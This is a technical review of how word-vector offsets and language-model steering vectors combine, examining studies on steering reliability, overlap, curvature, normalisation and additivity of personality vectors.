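If two offsets are equal in length and direction, the four word vectors form a parallelogram. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, tries to explain why word vectors often come close to this shape although nobody trains them to. The thesis includes the 2019 theory of Allen and Hospedales. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proposed another theory, also in 2019, in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*.

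The usual starting point is a quantity named pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often a word c appears near a word w with how often c appears overall:

PMI(w, c) = log (p(c | w) / p(c))

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the common version of skip-gram learns vectors whose dot products approximate PMI minus a constant. The constant and p(c) both cancel when one word vector is subtracted from another, so

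(a* − a) · c ≈ log (p(c | a*) / p(c | a)).

Two offsets are therefore equal if this ratio is the same for both pairs, for every neighbouring word c. For example, if "throne" is 20 times as common near "king" as near "man", it must also be 20 times as common near "queen" as near "woman". "Hive" probably breaks the condition, since it appears near "queen" for reasons unrelated to "king".

This condition may explain why analogies based on grammar work better than those based on general knowledge. Words such as "many" and "these" become more common near almost any noun when it changes from singular to plural. But "Seine" is much more common near "Paris" than near "France", and it doesn't help distinguish "Beijing" from "China". Each capital has its own associated words, which shift the offset between country and capital in a different direction for each pair.

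The condition describes perfect parallelograms, but actual offsets are often more than 70 degrees apart. It does not predict how far a given relation will depart from a perfect parallelogram, or how far it can depart before the analogy test fails. The paraphrases that Allen and Hospedales's theory relies on were also rare or poorly matched in Fournier and Dunbar's test. Allen hopes that understanding fixed word vectors will help explain the vectors inside large language models. But the derivation above, like Mikolov and colleagues' argument for adding word vectors, covers only skip-gram's single linear step.

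### What an average does to its members

The offsets used to compute a steering vector are the differences between paired activations. Measuring how similar each offset is to their mean, a natural way to check whether they agree, makes them look more alike than they are.

Fournier and colleagues derive the size of the effect. Take N offsets scaled to length 1, and let m be their average, (o₁ + … + o_N) / N. The direction of the average is m / ‖m‖. The mean similarity of the offsets to that direction is

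(1/N) × sum of oᵢ · m / ‖m‖ = m · m / ‖m‖ = ‖m‖.

So the mean similarity is simply the length of the average. Squaring that length gives N² dot products, each divided by N². N of them multiply an offset by itself and equal 1. The other N(N − 1) multiply two different offsets, and their average is C. Therefore

mean similarity to the average = √(1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × C).

With 50 pairs, the result is 0.14, not zero, when the offsets are completely unrelated, and 0.56 when their concentration is 0.295, as it is for the inflectional relations. The table gives more cases.

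| Concentration C | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0.295 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Two things raise these numbers. First, each offset is part of the average it is compared with, which explains the values in the first row. Using more pairs reduces this effect, and leaving each offset out of its own average removes it. Second, even with unlimited data, the similarity is the square root of the concentration, so a concentration of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.32. The average really is closer to each offset than the offsets are to each other, because averaging partly cancels their noise. But it is easy to mistake this similarity for the concentration.

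A stable average is also poor evidence that its members agree. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for 36 behaviours from random subsets of 500 pairs and compared each with the vector from all 500. For most behaviours, 150 pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.95. By the formula above, a concentration of only 0.06 would produce a similarity of about 0.97. Getting nearly the same direction from new examples shows that the average is well estimated, but two individual examples may still be almost at right angles.

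### How far steering examples agree

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether agreement among the examples matters for steering. They used the same 36 behaviours, each with its own set of multiple-choice questions, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Following Panickssery and colleagues, they built each vector from 250 pairs of activations. On 500 new questions per behaviour, they measured how much the vector raised the model's score for the answer showing the behaviour, relative to the other answer.

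Averaged over all behaviours, steering moved the scores in the intended direction, but it moved them the opposite way for about a third of the questions (3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour). Steering had larger effects and moved fewer scores the wrong way when the individual differences were more similar to their average. It also worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the steering direction.

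To measure agreement in absolute terms, Braun reports the typical length of a single difference divided by the length of the steering vector. This ratio would be 1 if the differences were identical, and it grows as they cancel out. It was close to 2 for the easiest behaviours to steer and above 4 for the hardest. If the differences within a behaviour were equally long, the ratio would be 1 divided by their mean similarity to the average. The averaging formula would then give a concentration of about 0.25 for a ratio of 2 and about 0.06 for a ratio of 4. By this estimate, even the easiest behaviours have offsets no more parallel than those of English inflections.

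Low agreement can also have a harmless cause. The answer showing the behaviour is A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, so each difference contains a part for the behaviour and a part for "A minus B" or "B minus A". The letter parts cancel in the average but make the individual differences less alike. If the behaviour part were identical in every pair, and the letter part were at right angles to it and 1.7 times as long, the ratio of lengths would be about 2 even though the model represents the behaviour consistently. The ratio alone doesn't distinguish this case from one where the behaviour itself has no common direction.

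High agreement among the differences can be misleading too. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt, some of which began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. They found that instructions made the differences agree much more closely. When the prompts had an instruction and no answer letter at the end, a vector built from ten pairs usually had a similarity above 0.95 to the one built from all pairs. Yet no type of prompt clearly produced better steering than the others.

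Word classes offer a likely explanation. If every positive prompt contains one instruction and every negative prompt contains another, the activations will lie in two separate regions, and all the arrows between them will be similar. Much of the agreement may then reflect the wording of the instructions. So agreement helps predict which behaviours a given method will steer well, but raising it by changing the prompts does not necessarily improve steering.

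The shuffled-pair control could separate these explanations. It would not change the steering vector at all, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means:

mean(a*ᵢ − aᵢ) = mean(a*ᵢ) − mean(aᵢ).

Pairing each positive example with the wrong negative one doesn't change the mean of the positives or the mean of the negatives, but, as Braun notes, it can change how well the individual differences agree. If the agreement stayed as high after shuffling, it would come from the two regions rather than from anything specific to the matched pairs. Braun and colleagues report the agreement only for the correct pairs.

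An offset that captures only the difference between two regions may be enough for steering. Making text more cheerful requires moving activations from where less cheerful text lies to where cheerful text lies, and a difference between regions does that. The analogy test is stricter because the offset must reach Paris, not just any capital. But the difference between two regions includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, such as the wording of an instruction, and adding the vector adds all of it.

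### Reliability across questions, behaviours and tasks

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) had already found this variation between questions in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered Llama 2 Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They varied the coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured, for each question, how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with it. For several behaviours, the preference fell as the coefficient increased on nearly half of the questions. In some of these cases the effects formed two clusters, one positive and one negative, so the average effect described hardly any of the questions.

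Part of the variation came from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the target behaviour, so the vector should not simply have encoded a letter. Still, the corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and a vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when the target answer was A. Balancing the examples removes the letter from the average, but the model can still respond to that average differently for each letter. Much of the variation remained unexplained after they accounted for the letters and for "Yes" and "No".

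Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues infer that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, meaning the behaviour and the questions used to represent it. They also changed the instructions that came before the test questions. Vectors that had worked well before the change usually still worked, though less well on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, which is a limitation when the goal is to make a model do something it rarely does.

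Multiple-choice results do not establish how a vector will affect longer text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the summaries that 13 models wrote of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They could control the summaries' topic, sentiment and readability, but the toxicity vector had little effect until its coefficient reached about 2. Beyond that, the models often repeated toxic words instead of writing a summary. Braun and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training. In the other summaries, large coefficients first introduced invented facts that fitted the intended trait and then caused repetition. The main results are averages over 250 articles, so they do not show how many individual summaries moved the wrong way.

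Personality seems harder to steer in open text. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and found directions in its activations that predicted the characters' scores. Before fitting a direction, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait to remove individual differences, which helped them find a stable direction. Steering along these directions reliably changed which statements the model chose when it had to pick five out of ten to describe itself, but its influence was limited in open-ended answers and when the prompt supplied other context.

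These studies use different models, traits and methods, so they don't support a general ranking of traits. They do show that a vector's success can depend on the kind of task. An interaction term therefore means little if the vectors were scored individually on different questions from those used to test the combination, because a vector that never worked on the combination's questions can look as if another vector suppressed it.

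### Different vectors with similar effects

Braun and colleagues' seven kinds of prompts also produced very different vectors for the same behaviour that steered about equally well on average. The vectors' cosine similarities ranged from 0.07, which is close to a right angle, to 0.86. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind of vector were usually easy to steer with the others. The effects on individual questions matched much less closely, and some kinds of vectors even tended to help on the questions where others did harm. Two vectors for the same behaviour can therefore have the same average effect while affecting different questions.

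Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim: infinitely many different vectors have the same effect on a model's output, so behaviour can never reveal which one represents the trait. Their argument starts from a small change to an activation. If the change is small enough, its effect on the output scores is approximately linear:

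output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation. Suppose there is a direction v₀ that the output ignores, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. Any multiple of v₀ works equally well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is correct, but it depends on such a direction existing. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. Since it has many more rows than columns, J need not map any direction to zero. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so it would have to map v₀ to zero for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath point to measurements in which Llama's activations varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. These measurements show where activations usually lie. They don't show that moving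 along the other dimensions leaves the later layers' output unchanged, which Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge they did not verify.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. They built a steering vector v for each trait, added a random vector at right angles to it, and used classifiers to compare the resulting text with text steered by v alone. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. However, the random vectors had a length of 1, whatever the length of v, so they may have been small compared with v. In a later test on three sets of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the ordinary prompts. They blame noisy classifiers, but noise would also weaken the evidence from the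 smaller differences.

They also compared v with the direction along which the activations varied most, found by principal component analysis. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the steered texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the reversed vector would have been an equally valid result. If both versions leave the sentiment about the same, neither vector may have changed it much, which is a simpler explanation than opposite vectors having the same effect. Comparing the text steered by each vector with unsteered text would test this.

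Another experiment gave the added vector the same length as v and measured how the scores for all possible next tokens changed. The table shows four of the ten cases.

| Model and trait | From no steering to v | From v to v plus a perpendicular vector | From v to a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
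| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 |

If the perpendicular vectors had no effect, the middle column would be close to zero. Across all ten cases, it was between 54% and 105% of the first column, so adding a perpendicular vector often changed the scores about as much as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the middle column is always smaller than the last. This is expected, because the last column measures the change when a random vector replaces v, which removes the effect of v as well as adding the effect of the random vector. If the two effects were independent, their combined size would be the square root of the sum of their squares. For formality in Llama, √(119.1² + 64.4²) is 135.4, close to the measured 136.6.

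The evidence is therefore compatible with the claim that vectors with different effects on the output as a whole can have similar effects on the one trait a researcher measures. Braun and colleagues' results support this claim more directly. The evidence does not show the stronger claim that most directions leave the output unchanged. But even the weaker claim means that we can't infer that a vector is the model's representation of politeness just because it makes text more polite. This matters more once a second vector is involved, because two politeness vectors that score alike on their own may differ in their other effects, and so in how they affect cheerfulness.

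### Controls with random vectors and shuffled labels

Replacing the steering vector with a random vector of the same length shows how much of an effect comes from changing the activation at all, regardless of direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath made this comparison but reported the effect on token scores, not on the traits. Braun and colleagues compared steered answers only with unsteered ones. Tan and colleagues' negative coefficients provide a different check, similar to Linzen's backwards offset, because the behaviour should decrease when the vector is reversed.

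Shuffling the labels would be closer to the controls for word embeddings. For each pair, the researcher would toss a coin to decide which activation counts as showing the behaviour, then build a vector as usual. This keeps the questions, the activations and the averaging but destroys the link to the behaviour. Shuffling the pairs instead would leave the vector the same. Tan and colleagues randomised the letters A and B, which keeps the link to the behaviour and so serves another purpose.

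A vector built from shuffled labels would usually be much shorter than the real one, because the differences it averages largely cancel. If all differences have length L, the shuffled vector from 500 pairs has a typical length of L/√500, or about 0.04 L. Braun reports ratios that put the real vectors at about 0.5 L for the easiest behaviours, and a ratio of 4 would mean 0.25 L for a hard one. Even that is more than five times the length expected by chance, so a vector can capture a real difference between two sets of activations and still steer unreliably. To compare the two vectors' effects on behaviour, a researcher would need to scale the shuffled vector to the length of the real one. Otherwise the real vector could have a larger effect just because it is longer.

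## What happens inside the model when vectors are added

When two steering vectors are added at the same layer, the activation there changes by exactly their sum. A vector can still have less effect when combined with another than it has alone, for four reasons. The two vectors may overlap. Their sum may be so long that it damages the text, or each vector may make up so little of the sum that its trait fades. Later layers may respond to the pair differently than to either vector alone. If the vectors are added at different layers, the earlier one changes the activations that the later one is added to.

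### Overlapping directions

Suppose a politeness vector p and a cheerfulness vector c both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The cheerfulness vector then splits into a part along p and a part at right angles to it:

c = 0.6p + 0.8q,

where q has length 1 and is perpendicular to p. Adding c therefore also moves the activation 0.6 units towards politeness. In general, the shift along a vector vᵢ of length 1 is

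αᵢ + Σ αⱼ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other vectors.

| Added | Shift along p | Shift along c | Length of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| c | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| p + c | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.79 |
| p − c | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.89 |

If a researcher wants polite but gloomy replies and adds p − c, the politeness vector minus the cheerfulness vector, each shift is only 40% of the intended size. Adding p + c to get polite and cheerful replies makes both shifts 60% too large, which coefficients of 0.625 instead of 1 would correct.

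Overlap does not by itself break additivity. The shift along p with both vectors is 1.6, the sum of the shifts each vector causes alone, so the interaction term is zero. A test of the cheerfulness vector alone would show its side effect on politeness, provided the test measures both traits.

Real steering vectors overlap by similar amounts. At one layer, Ghasemi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.46 between their "casual" and "empathetic" vectors and −0.45 between "concise" and "expert". If "concise" and "expert" are scaled to equal length and added at equal strength, each keeps 55% of the shift it would produce alone along its own direction.

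### The length of a sum and the dilution of an average

If n vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of C, their sum has length

√(n + n(n − 1)C).

For perpendicular vectors, C is 0 and the sum has length √n. Dividing the sum by n gives the average, which is never longer than 1 but contains each vector at only 1/n of its strength.

| Number of vectors | Length of sum, perpendicular | Length of sum, cosine 0.8 | Strength of each vector in the average |
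|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.79 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 4.58 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 9.06 | 0.10 |

*SYNC* describes BILLY, a method that averages persona vectors to avoid the large displacements that summing causes. But averaging also dilutes each vector. In an average of ten vectors, each has a coefficient of 0.1, so a trait that appears only at 0.5 or more will vanish even if the other nine don't interfere with it. To distinguish dilution from interference, a researcher has to compare the average of n vectors with each vector alone at 1/n of its strength.

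*SYNC* also describes a 2024 study in which eight ways of merging steering vectors, including sums and means, were all less reliable than the individual vectors. Dilution can't explain the failures of an unweighted sum, because the sum keeps every vector at full strength.

A related problem is that when vectors differ in length, their sum points mostly along the longer one. If one vector has length 10 and a perpendicular one has length 2, their sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the longer vector and 0.20 with the shorter. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the lengths of their trait vectors varied widely and that the longest vector at one layer was not always the longest at another. Coefficients that balance two traits at layer 10 may therefore let one of them dominate at layer 20.

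A steering vector's relative length also depends on the activation it is added to. In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) measured unsteered activations on one prompt in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model with 32 layers. Their length grew from 4.7 at layer 5 to 84.7 at the last layer. A steering vector of length 5 would be longer than the activation at layer 5, but only 6% as long as the activation at the last layer.

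### How later layers respond to two vectors

Let F(h) be any score that the rest of the model produces from an activation h, such as the log-probability of a polite opening word. Write a = α₁v₁ and b = α₂v₂ for the two scaled steering vectors. For moderate shifts, the score with both is approximately

F(h + a + b) ≈ F(h) + g·a + g·b + ½aᵀHa + ½bᵀHb + aᵀHb.

Here g is the gradient, which holds the slope of the score in every direction, and H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how those slopes change as the activation moves. In the interaction term, everything cancels except the last part:

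interaction term ≈ aᵀHb = α₁α₂ v₁ᵀHv₂.

This cross term measures how much a step along one vector changes the slope along the other. As the coefficients increase, it grows faster than the vectors' separate effects. Suppose each vector alone raises a score by 1 point per unit of its coefficient, and v₁ᵀHv₂ is −0.1. With both coefficients at 1, the pair raises the score by 1.9 points instead of 2, a loss of 5%. With both at 5, it raises the score by 7.5 points instead of 10, a loss of 25%. Two vectors can therefore look additive when tested with small coefficients but interfere when someone later uses larger ones.

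Making the vectors perpendicular doesn't remove the cross term unless the score happens to curve in a convenient way, for example equally in all directions. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured this curvature for four behaviours in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The sharpest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the weakest in every case. Even a ratio of 50 is enough to matter. If the curvature is 50 along one axis and 1 along another, and two perpendicular vectors of length 1 each lie midway between the axes, then

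v₁ᵀHv₂ = (50 − 1)/2 = 24.5,

which is almost as large as each vector's curvature along itself, 25.5. Azizi and colleagues studied vectors one at a time, so they did not measure how large the cross term is for actual pairs of traits.

They did show where the curvature comes from. Their score was the log-probability of a chosen first word, and its Hessian has two parts. One comes from converting token scores into probabilities, and the other from the nonlinearity of the layers. They report that the first part usually dominates. It would be present even if every layer were linear, so an interaction term in log-probabilities doesn't prove that the layers combine the two vectors nonlinearly. A researcher who wants to test the layers should also look at the raw token scores.

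The case for near-linear layers comes from Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*. They approximated what each layer does to a small shift δ in the last token's activation by multiplication with a matrix:

δ at the next layer ≈ A δ.

If this holds, the two vectors' shifts pass through the model without affecting each other. Nettasinghe and Joseph used a compressed, 32-dimensional version of this model to predict how strongly a vector added at each layer would change a final readout, and compared the predictions with the results of real interventions. The average rank correlation was about 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2 model they tested, 0.81 in the next and 0.995 in GPT-2-large.

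However, their measurement can't detect the curvature. They added and subtracted a small multiple ε of the vector and took

(F(h + εv) − F(h − εv)) / 2ε.

The second-order term, ½ε²vᵀHv, is the same on both sides and cancels. The high correlations show that a small linear model captures the slopes well, which is useful for choosing a layer, but they don't show at what strength the response stops being linear. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports that the effect of steering on log-odds is linear only up to some strength, which differs between datasets. Beyond that strength, the model's choices between two answers move towards chance.

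The model's response may also change too abruptly for any second-order formula to describe. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions where small changes to an activation hardly alter the output, separated by boundaries where small changes alter it a lot. The boundaries sharpen with model size and training. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that this robustness depends on the direction of the change. Suppose a boundary lies 1.5 units away along some direction, and each of two vectors moves the activation 1 unit towards it. Neither vector has much effect alone, but together they cross the boundary. If each moved the activation 2 units, either alone would cross, and adding the other would change almost nothing. The interaction term is positive in the first case and negative in the second, although the vectors'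 directions are the same.

Nettasinghe and Joseph found that larger models are easier to describe linearly. This is compatible with larger models having sharper boundaries if the response is smooth inside a region and jumps at its edge.

### What normalisation does to a larger activation

One nonlinear step occurs in nearly every layer. *Angular Steering* (2025) notes that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all normalise the activation before each attention and feed-forward part. Apart from a learned multiplier for each dimension, this step, RMSNorm, is

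h → √d × h / ‖h‖,

where d is the number of entries in the activation. The part that follows always receives a vector of length √d (before those multipliers), however far steering has pushed the activation. Each added vector therefore shrinks everything else that this part receives, including the other steering vectors.

If an activation and two steering vectors all have length 10 and are perpendicular to one another, adding one vector gives it a share of 10/√200, or 0.71, of the normalised activation. Adding both gives each a share of 10/√300, or 0.58, which is 18% lower even though the vectors don't overlap. If the steering vectors have length 2 instead, adding the second reduces the first's share only from 0.196 to 0.192. Normalisation therefore weakens each vector much more when the combined shift is large.

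*Angular Steering* concludes that direction matters and length does not. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only an activation's direction recognised truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well as classifiers given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance. So far, these results support the conclusion of *Angular Steering*.

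But length affected the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations towards a concept until the cosine was 0.7, then varied only the length. In every comparison at that strength, making the activation 20% longer than normal gave the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They suggest that keeping the length fixed leaves too little of everything else the activation carries, because a cosine of 0.7 with the concept shrinks the rest to √(1 − 0.7²), or 71% of the original length.

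The structure of the residual stream suggests another reason. The attention and feed-forward layers read a normalised copy of the stream but add their output to the original. Those outputs do not grow in proportion to the stream's length, so each later layer changes the direction of a longer activation less. Two steered activations that start with the same direction but different lengths can therefore end up pointing in different directions.

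### Vectors at successive layers

Researchers sometimes add each vector at a different layer, often the one where it worked best alone. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, write out what happens then. If f stands for the layers between the two additions, the activation after the second one is

x₂ = f(x₁ + α₁v₁) + α₂v₂.

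The researcher built v₂ from unsteered activations, f(x₁), but once v₁ has been added, the model adds v₂ to f(x₁ + α₁v₁). Hoppe and colleagues argue that v₂ may no longer match its trait among these shifted activations, so they train each later vector on shifted activations.

Adding v₂ still moves the activation by α₂v₂, whatever was there before. But the early vector has changed the starting point, and with it the slope of the score along v₂. To second order, this effect is the cross term again, with v₁ replaced by Av₁, the early vector as transformed by the intervening layers. The relevant overlap is also between v₂ and Av₁. For example, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1) are perpendicular, but if the intervening layers turn v₁ into (0.6, 0.8), its cosine with v₂ is 0.8 when v₂ is added.

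Layers do transform vectors in this way. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate steering vector at each layer to produce the same improvement in reasoning, then followed the shift each one caused through the rest of the model. The shifts from early vectors did not simply turn into the vectors trained at later layers. At the final layer, the effects fell into roughly three groups of directions, and the effect of the vector trained at that layer had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the others. Comparing two traits' vectors at a single layer is therefore a poor guide to how they will combine when one is added at an early layer and the other at a late one.

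Evidence is mixed on whether adding vectors at separate layers helps. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding several vectors at one layer could be destructive, and a 2025 study by Stolfo and colleagues that had more success with separate layers. But *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) suggests that vectors at different layers can amplify each other until the text becomes incoherent. Both outcomes are plausible, because separating the vectors avoids direct overlap, but the layers in between can then enlarge the earlier vector or change its direction.

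### Three vectors over twelve layers

Deng looked inside Qwen3.5-4B for the causes of collapse, using three vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism (a terse style). Deng computed each vector by subtracting the average activation on a neutral prompt from the average activation on a statement of that attitude, then scaling the result to length 1. Deng added all three vectors to the attention output in each layer from 9 through 20, with a strength of 0.5. The test prompt was a chief executive's memo about closing a project.

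At layer 18, the activations were 3.4 times their normal length, but by the last layer they were only 1.09 times normal. The probability of the most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%.

Less than half of the growth in the activation's length comes from added vectors piling up from layer to layer, the cause Deng gives. Three vectors of length 1 at a strength of 0.5 can lengthen the activation by at most 1.5 per layer, or 18 over 12 layers. At layer 20 its length was 67.9 instead of 20.0, an increase of 48. At least 30 of this must come from the model's own layers, whose outputs changed in response to the shifted activations.

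Deng also measured the cosine similarity between the last layer's activation and each of the three vectors. When Deng added one vector at a time, its similarity to the activation was between 0.64 and 0.66. With all three added, the similarities were between 0.38 and 0.43. Deng attributes the drop to overlap among the vectors, which had pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87. When they are summed, the part they share accumulates and the part that distinguishes each one makes up a smaller share of the sum, which Deng argues should reduce the activation's similarity to all three.

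The averaging formula for word offsets shows otherwise. It gives three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.8 a similarity to their average, and so to their sum, of

√(1/3 + (2/3) × 0.8) = 0.93.

Each of the three vectors consists mostly of the shared part, so a sum that does too stays close to all of them.

The activation also contains whatever was there before steering, which lowers all these cosines. Suppose this unsteered part is perpendicular to the three vectors, and one vector alone reaches an alignment of 0.65. If shifts simply added, all three vectors would reach 0.86 at full strength, or 0.58 if they divided one vector's strength among them. The measured values are well below both, so overlap alone does not predict the fall.

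What overlap does predict is that the traits become hard to tell apart. At a cosine of 0.8, each vector can be written as

vᵢ = 0.89s + 0.45dᵢ,

where s is the shared direction and dᵢ is the part specific to that trait. The shared part is twice as long as the specific part in a single vector, but six times as long in the sum. Another of Deng's measurements fits this. In a gentler set-up that kept the length of each attention output fixed, Deng measured the shift at layer 22 along the first vector and along the parts specific to the second and third.

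| Vectors as added | Along the first vector | Specific to the second | Specific to the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 1.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Made perpendicular first | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

When the vectors overlapped, the third vector's own part was only slightly weaker, but the first direction, which includes most of what the vectors share, was almost twice as strong. Some of this shared part probably has nothing to do with empathy or terseness, because all three vectors come from subtracting the same neutral prompt from an abstract statement about how to confess failure. Each vector therefore contains the difference between that kind of statement and a business memo.

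Overlap does not seem to cause the collapse either. The model solved 46 of 50 school maths problems with the overlapping vectors in the same gentler set-up, as many as without steering, but only two with the plain sum.

The remaining possible causes are the size of the shift, the nonlinear response to it, and the repeated additions. Deng's experiment can't separate them because it compared each vector alone with all three together, which changed the number of directions and probably the size of the shift at the same time. Adding one vector at 2.8 times its usual coefficient would match the length of the three-vector sum while using only one direction. If its alignment fell just as far, the cause would not be interference between traits.

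The strength of 0.5 is also far beyond practical use. On ordinary text, it raised the model's perplexity from 15 to about 128,000, while a strength of 0.05 raised it only to 22. The fall in alignment was measured in a model that had already broken down, and may not occur at strengths where the model still writes sensible text.

### Perpendicular vectors with the same effect

Two steering vectors with a cosine near zero can still interact in later layers, although many researchers treat such a cosine as a sign that the vectors control separate things. At the layer where the vectors are added, moving along one leaves the activation's projection onto the other nearly unchanged. But Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that removing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers.

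Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model whose activations have 2,048 numbers, is a more extreme case. More than 800 vectors, all perpendicular to one another, each make it answer with program code. The search starts with one such vector, added at layer 8. An optimisation procedure then looks hundreds of times for a new vector that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones but produces nearly the same activations at layer 16. Most of the resulting vectors produce Python, and a few produce other languages. They also work on prompts other than the one used in the search. Their length is about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and they stop working if scaled down to 7.

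With the average of the first 20 vectors, the model gave an ordinary refusal to a request that each vector alone had turned into code. This counts against the simple explanation that the model has one "code" direction and that every vector contains some of it, along with a lot of irrelevant material. If each vector contained the same amount of that direction, their average would contain that amount too and should also produce code.

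The failure looks more like dilution, in which averaging shrinks the combined vector below the length it needs to work. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is 4.5 for 20 vectors, and even a single vector fails at length 7. Multiplying the average by √n restores its length, and the model writes code again. With 16 vectors, each would then contribute a length of only 5, too little to work alone. The same rescaling was less reliable for three other behaviours.

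These vectors came from a search designed to find duplicates, so ordinary steering vectors for politeness and honesty may not behave this way. Not every behaviour has interchangeable directions, either. When *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained replacements perpendicular to its original reasoning vectors at two layers, neither worked as well as the original. Still, the code vectors show that a cosine of zero between two vectors doesn't prove that their effects are separate.

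## How default behaviour can pass for successful composition

Researchers can't tell from the angle between two steering vectors whether their effects add, so they have to score the steered text. The strongest published case for additive effects is *PERSONA*, in which Xiachong Feng, Liang Zhao and colleagues added vectors for personality traits. Readers can use the reported scores to calculate interaction terms that the paper does not give. Some of these terms support the paper's conclusions and others contradict them, and one of its best-looking results comes mostly from the model's default behaviour.

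### Ten personality vectors

Feng and colleagues built two vectors for each of the Big Five dimensions, one for each end. Extraversion, for example, has an Outgoing and a Solitary vector. They followed the method of a 2025 paper on "persona vectors" by Chen and colleagues. For each trait, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote five pairs of contrasting instructions and 40 questions meant to bring out the trait. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, answered half of the questions, both with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to suppress it. Each vector is the usual difference in means. Feng and colleagues tried five layers and chose layer 20, where the vectors worked best on average.

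They kept the other 20 questions for testing. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the trait. The ratings look sound. Two judge models from other companies gave nearly the same averages, and on a sample of 200 answers the correlation with three human experts averaged 0.91. However, all 200 answers came from the model either unsteered or steered with a single vector, so the human comparison does not cover combinations.

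### A pair whose effects add

In one test, Feng and colleagues added the Inventive and Nervous vectors, each with a coefficient of 1, and scored three traits.

| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Interaction term | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

All three interaction terms are close to zero, while the vectors raise their own traits by 25 and 33 points, so the effects are at least roughly additive here. Feng and colleagues give no margins of error for this test, but in a similar one their 95% intervals were about 1.2 points either way. The margin for an interaction term would be twice that, about 2.4 points, so the test could miss a loss of about a tenth of either effect.

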